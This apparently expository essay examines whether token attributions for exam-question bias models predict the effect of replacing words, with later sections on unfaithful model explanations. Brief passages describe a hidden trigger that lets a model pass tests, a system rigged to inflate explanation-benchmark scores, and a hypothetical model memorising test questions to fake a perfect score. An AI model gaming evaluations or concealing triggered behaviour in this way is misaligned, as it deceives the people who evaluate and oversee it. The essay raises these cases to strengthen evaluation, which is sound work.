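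Some of this error comes from the exam data, because each question's DIF is an estimate from a limited number of students, with an average standard error of 0.27. This sampling error makes up about 27% of the variance, so even a perfect model could not exceed an R² of about .73. The model for the comparison between Native American and White students had an R² of only .04, so its attributions could pass the replacement test perfectly and still be almost useless for finding unfair questions.

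On the third claim, Maeda and Lu warn that attributions reflect correlation. Even if the phrase "read the following story" had a high attribution, deleting it might not change the DIF, because one group may be better at reading stories. Maeda and Lu also left reading and listening passages out of the models' input, which affected 37% of the questions, so a word like "story" may have marked questions with a missing passage. Replacing "story" with [UNK] could then lower the predicted DIF as the attribution implies, even though students who read the same passage would give the same answers.

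The word "summarize" raises a similar problem. It favours female students, and words like it tend to appear in writing questions. Maeda and Lu suggest that female students may write better than male students with the same total score. If so, rewording the question would not remove the difference, which may be one the exam should measure.

Testing the third claim requires an experiment in which some students get the original question and others get the revised one. With as many students per version as in the existing data, the difference between the two DIF values would have a standard error of about 0.38, which is too large to detect a change of 0.1 from one question. Making the same kind of revision to about 60 questions would reduce the standard error of the average change to 0.05.

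### Other words and other models

Even then, a pass supports the first claim only for the kind of replacement tested. We learn little from it about words with faint colours, which the test leaves alone, or about several words changed together. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, compared explanation methods on a sentiment classifier for film reviews. Occlusion scores each word by the effect of deleting it alone, so it is the best at ranking single deletions. But when they deleted the highest-ranked words cumulatively, the output fell by an average of 0.509 with occlusion, 0.612 with SHAP and 0.682 with LIME, so occlusion was worse at finding words that matter together.

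A pass also applies to only one trained model. The attributions from Maeda and Lu's two random seeds correlated at only .66 for the continuous model and .60 for the categorical one. SHAP's partition option does not sample at random, so these figures reflect differences between the trained models. They measure the stability of the attributions, not their accuracy. If replacing "narrator" lowers the predicted DIF by 0.10 in one model and by 0.02 in the other, attributions of 0.10 and 0.02 would disagree, but each would be right for its own model. A method that used the number of letters in a word as its attribution would give identical values for both models and be wrong about both.

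Maeda and Lu used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how stable an average over several models would be. If attributions from two models correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k models is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For two models, this gives .80 for the continuous kind and .75 for the categorical kind. Averaging five categorical models would give about .88. Averaging two models also raised the correlation between the attributions and observed DIF by about 10%. Maeda and Lu describe this as an improvement in accuracy, but the correlation measures agreement with exam results, so the increase does not show that the averaged attributions predict output changes any better.

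One could test this by replacing the token in both models, averaging the two output changes and comparing the result with the averaged attribution. For the categorical model, one has to average the class attributions before merging them. If a token's attribution for the female-favouring class is 0.02 in one model and −0.02 in the other, the average is 0. But if its male-favouring attributions are not positive, merging first would give 0.02 and 0, which average 0.01.

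Other text classifiers also show instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that, across five training seeds of a film-review classifier, the order of importance was unstable for 14.5% of pairs of adjacent tokens. Training for three passes through the data instead of one did not change the figure. The study ranked tokens by attention, so the figure may not hold for SHAP.

Disagreement between seeds can also come from the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that versions of SHAP that use random samples can give different values for the same model and input. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) avoids this problem by applying a deterministic method to classifiers trained with 200 different seeds. It compares only models with similar accuracy, on texts they all label the same way. Differences between their explanations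 must then come from the models.

### Realistic edits

A question writer would replace "narrator" with another word, not with [UNK]. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) tested whether attributions predict the effects of realistic edits on models that answer questions about a text. In one example, a model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to both occurrences of "documentary" in the text, but changing either or both to "romance" did not change the answer.

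In one study, researchers wrote four versions of each of 50 yes/no questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed in any version. They then tried to predict this from the total attribution of the edited words in the original text. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients were each right for 72% of the questions, compared with 84% for a method that assigns attributions to pairs of tokens. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 52%.

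The gap between 72% and 84% is only six questions, and each method used the cut-off that gave it the highest accuracy on the same questions used to compare them. In two other experiments, the best pairwise method led the best token method by only about two percentage points. The study also recorded only whether the answer changed, not how much its probability changed. Editing "documentary" could have lowered the probability of "yes" by the full amount of its attribution without changing the answer, so the example does not show that the token replacement test would have failed.

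Token attributions did worse in later work. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a language model to predict how another model would answer a second question about a passage, with and without an explanation of that model's first answer. Naming the most important token changed prediction accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points across three models, while quoting the most important sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

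This is weak evidence that the attributions are poor forecasts, because the explanations named the token without giving its value, and the second question could concern a different part of the passage. But it suggests that people can predict little about what the model will do next from a highlighted word alone. Testing whether attributions help with revising exam questions would require comparing them with the output changes from revisions that question writers make in practice.

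### Behaviour and internal computation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this general kind measure only self-consistency, not faithfulness. They discuss explanations that language models write in ordinary language, which researchers often test by editing the input and checking whether the answer and the explanation still fit together. Consistency with the model's answers is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes.

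The objection applies differently to token attributions. SHAP calculates its values entirely from a model's outputs. Suppose one model computes its predictions and another looks up the same predictions in a table that covers every input. Their SHAP values will match, and so will the changes in their outputs when tokens are replaced, so neither SHAP nor the replacement test can distinguish the two models.

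Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption behind many such tests, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that this assumption is hard to apply to language models because the same model can give different answers to the same input. This variation affects the replacement test less if the test uses predicted scores or probabilities, as Maeda and Lu did, instead of a single sampled answer.

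Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend a behavioural standard, under which a faithful explanation should make the model's answers to similar inputs easier to predict. They consider this the main benefit of explanations for people. They asked 18 language models to make predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted the answers for similar cases that differed in at most two features. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

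A behavioural test can show that an explanation is unfaithful without access to the model's internals. In a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 opted not to swerve, which killed four men instead of four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, the model opted to swerve, contrary to that principle.

However, their results also support part of the objection. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer provided 28% to 33% of the possible improvement, compared with 30% to 36% for a model's own explanations, so most of the benefit did not depend on special access to the model's reasoning. The benefit also does not appear in every setting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help other models predict the Qwen models' behaviour. After training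 intended to improve the explanations, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

A question writer who wants to know how a revision will affect predicted DIF needs to consider the model's internal computation only if it affects behaviour. The internal computation matters more to someone checking for a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes a model behave differently, because a model with such a trigger could pass the replacement test on every text that lacks the phrase. The replacement test also falls short of the behavioural standard, which concerns related inputs that people might actually use, because people wouldn't use a question containing [UNK].

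### Agreement and validity

A definition from August 2026 covers both the accuracy of the forecast and the suitability of the replacement. It comes from Guide Labs, a company that develops language models with built-in explanations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

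- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them.

The replacement test replaces the token with the highest or lowest attribution, and the attribution φ agrees with the change in output Δ if |Δ − φ| ≤ ξ. Maeda and Lu did not set the tolerance ξ, so their results cannot be divided into passes and failures. Under a strict reading, the condition must hold for every question. The largest error cannot be smaller than the RMSE, so for the continuous model ξ would have to be at least 0.053 for female-favouring tokens and 0.102 for male-favouring ones.

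A looser version would require only a share of the errors to fall within the tolerance. If the errors are normally distributed, about 94% of the errors for female-favouring tokens are within 0.1, compared with about 66% for male-favouring tokens. Whether 0.1 is a sensible tolerance depends on the decision, and it would be too wide for choosing between two words with attributions of 0.05 and 0.08.

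The choice of interventions can determine which attributions count as more faithful. In the soup review, one can compare the Shapley values with attributions that give each word the effect of removing only that word.

| Attributions | Largest error when removing one word | Largest error when removing any set of words |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Single-word effects | 0 | 0.08 |

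With a tolerance of 0.05, both sets of attributions pass for single words, but only the Shapley values pass for all sets.

The 2025 study does not appear to meet the validity condition, whatever its correlations, because Maeda and Lu describe no training on questions with [UNK] in place of a word. This verdict may be too harsh, since the condition concerns training, and a model not trained this way could still respond sensibly to [UNK]. The condition also suits Guide Labs' own model, Steerling-8B, which learned to reconstruct masked text. Still, the condition explicitly addresses whether there was any reason to expect the model to respond sensibly to the altered text, which a correlation cannot show.

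### Finding the cause of a failure

A large replacement error does not by itself show that an attribution is wrong. The table lists four possible causes, starting with the easiest to check.

| Possible cause | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sign error | φ and Δ have opposite signs by definition, or the code subtracts in the wrong order | Align the signs and recalculate, with no new model runs |
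| Substitute | The test and the attribution use different substitutes, or the substitute itself shifts the output | Repeat the test with the attribution's own substitute, and replace random tokens |
| Poor attribution | The method used too few model runs or the software has a fault | Increase the number of runs, and compare with exact values on short texts |
| Interaction | The attribution correctly divides a joint effect among several tokens | Replace the tokens separately and together |

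Suppose "narrator" has an estimated Shapley value of 0.05, with [MASK] as the reference, and replacing the word with [UNK] lowers the output by 0.11. The attribution has the correct sign, but its error is 0.06. Replacing the word with [MASK] instead lowers the output by 0.09, so the choice of substitute accounts for 0.02 of the error. Re-estimating the Shapley value with many more model runs gives 0.06, so poor estimation accounts for another 0.01.

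The remaining 0.03 should come from interactions. Suppose that masking "feelings" alone lowers the output by 0.07 and masking both words lowers it by 0.10. The interaction is then 0.09 + 0.07 − 0.10 = 0.06. If these are the only words that interact, a Shapley value leaves out half of the interaction, which is the missing 0.03.

Only the 0.01 error from poor estimation counts against the attribution as a Shapley value, while the error from interactions counts against reading that value as a regression coefficient. Shanklin and colleagues explain that these are separate matters because an attribution has no single fixed interpretation. People can read the same numbers as forecasts of output changes, as a ranking, or as a way to select the most important features. Numbers that fail as forecasts may still be useful for the other purposes.

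A sign error is unlikely to explain the correlation of .28 in the continuous model, because φ and Δ both refer to the predicted DIF and reversing the sign of either would only change the correlation to −.28. The other three causes remain possible.

### Explanations and models tuned to the test

A pass is weaker evidence if someone has adjusted the attributions or the model to achieve it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily this can happen with comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when the important words are deleted.

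Researchers trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an ordinary text, only its important words, or the text without those words. Their system returned the original model's prediction for ordinary texts, but set the probability of the predicted class to zero if the important words were missing. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while predictions on ordinary reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the unaltered model.

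The inflated scores correctly describe how the altered system responds to texts with missing words. They are misleading because people use the system on ordinary texts, where nothing has improved.

A similar trick could defeat the token replacement test. If SHAP uses [MASK] and the test uses [UNK], a developer can change how a model responds to [UNK] without changing any attribution. A system that stored the test questions could recognise each altered question and return the original prediction minus φ, which would give an RMSE of zero. If the developer trained the system on those altered questions, it would even meet Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. An evaluator can make this harder by using new questions and not announcing the replacement token in advance.

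Optimising the explanation instead of the model may do less harm. Zhou and Shah searched for the word rankings with the best combined score on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their rankings scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method they tested. The rankings also did well on average on several other tests and were competitive at finding features already known to matter, although Zhou and Shah had worried that they would do badly on everything else.

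If someone chooses attributions because they pass a test, passing that test is no longer independent evidence for them. An analyst who tries SHAP's three context settings with each of two mask tokens gets six correlations, and the highest will tend to overstate how well that combination works on new questions. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the combination on half of the questions and reporting the result on the other half. If the analyst optimised the attributions separately for each text, new texts do not help, because each would get its own optimised attributions. The analyst would have to hold back some of the replacements, for example by fitting the attributions to single-word changes and testing them on pairs of words.
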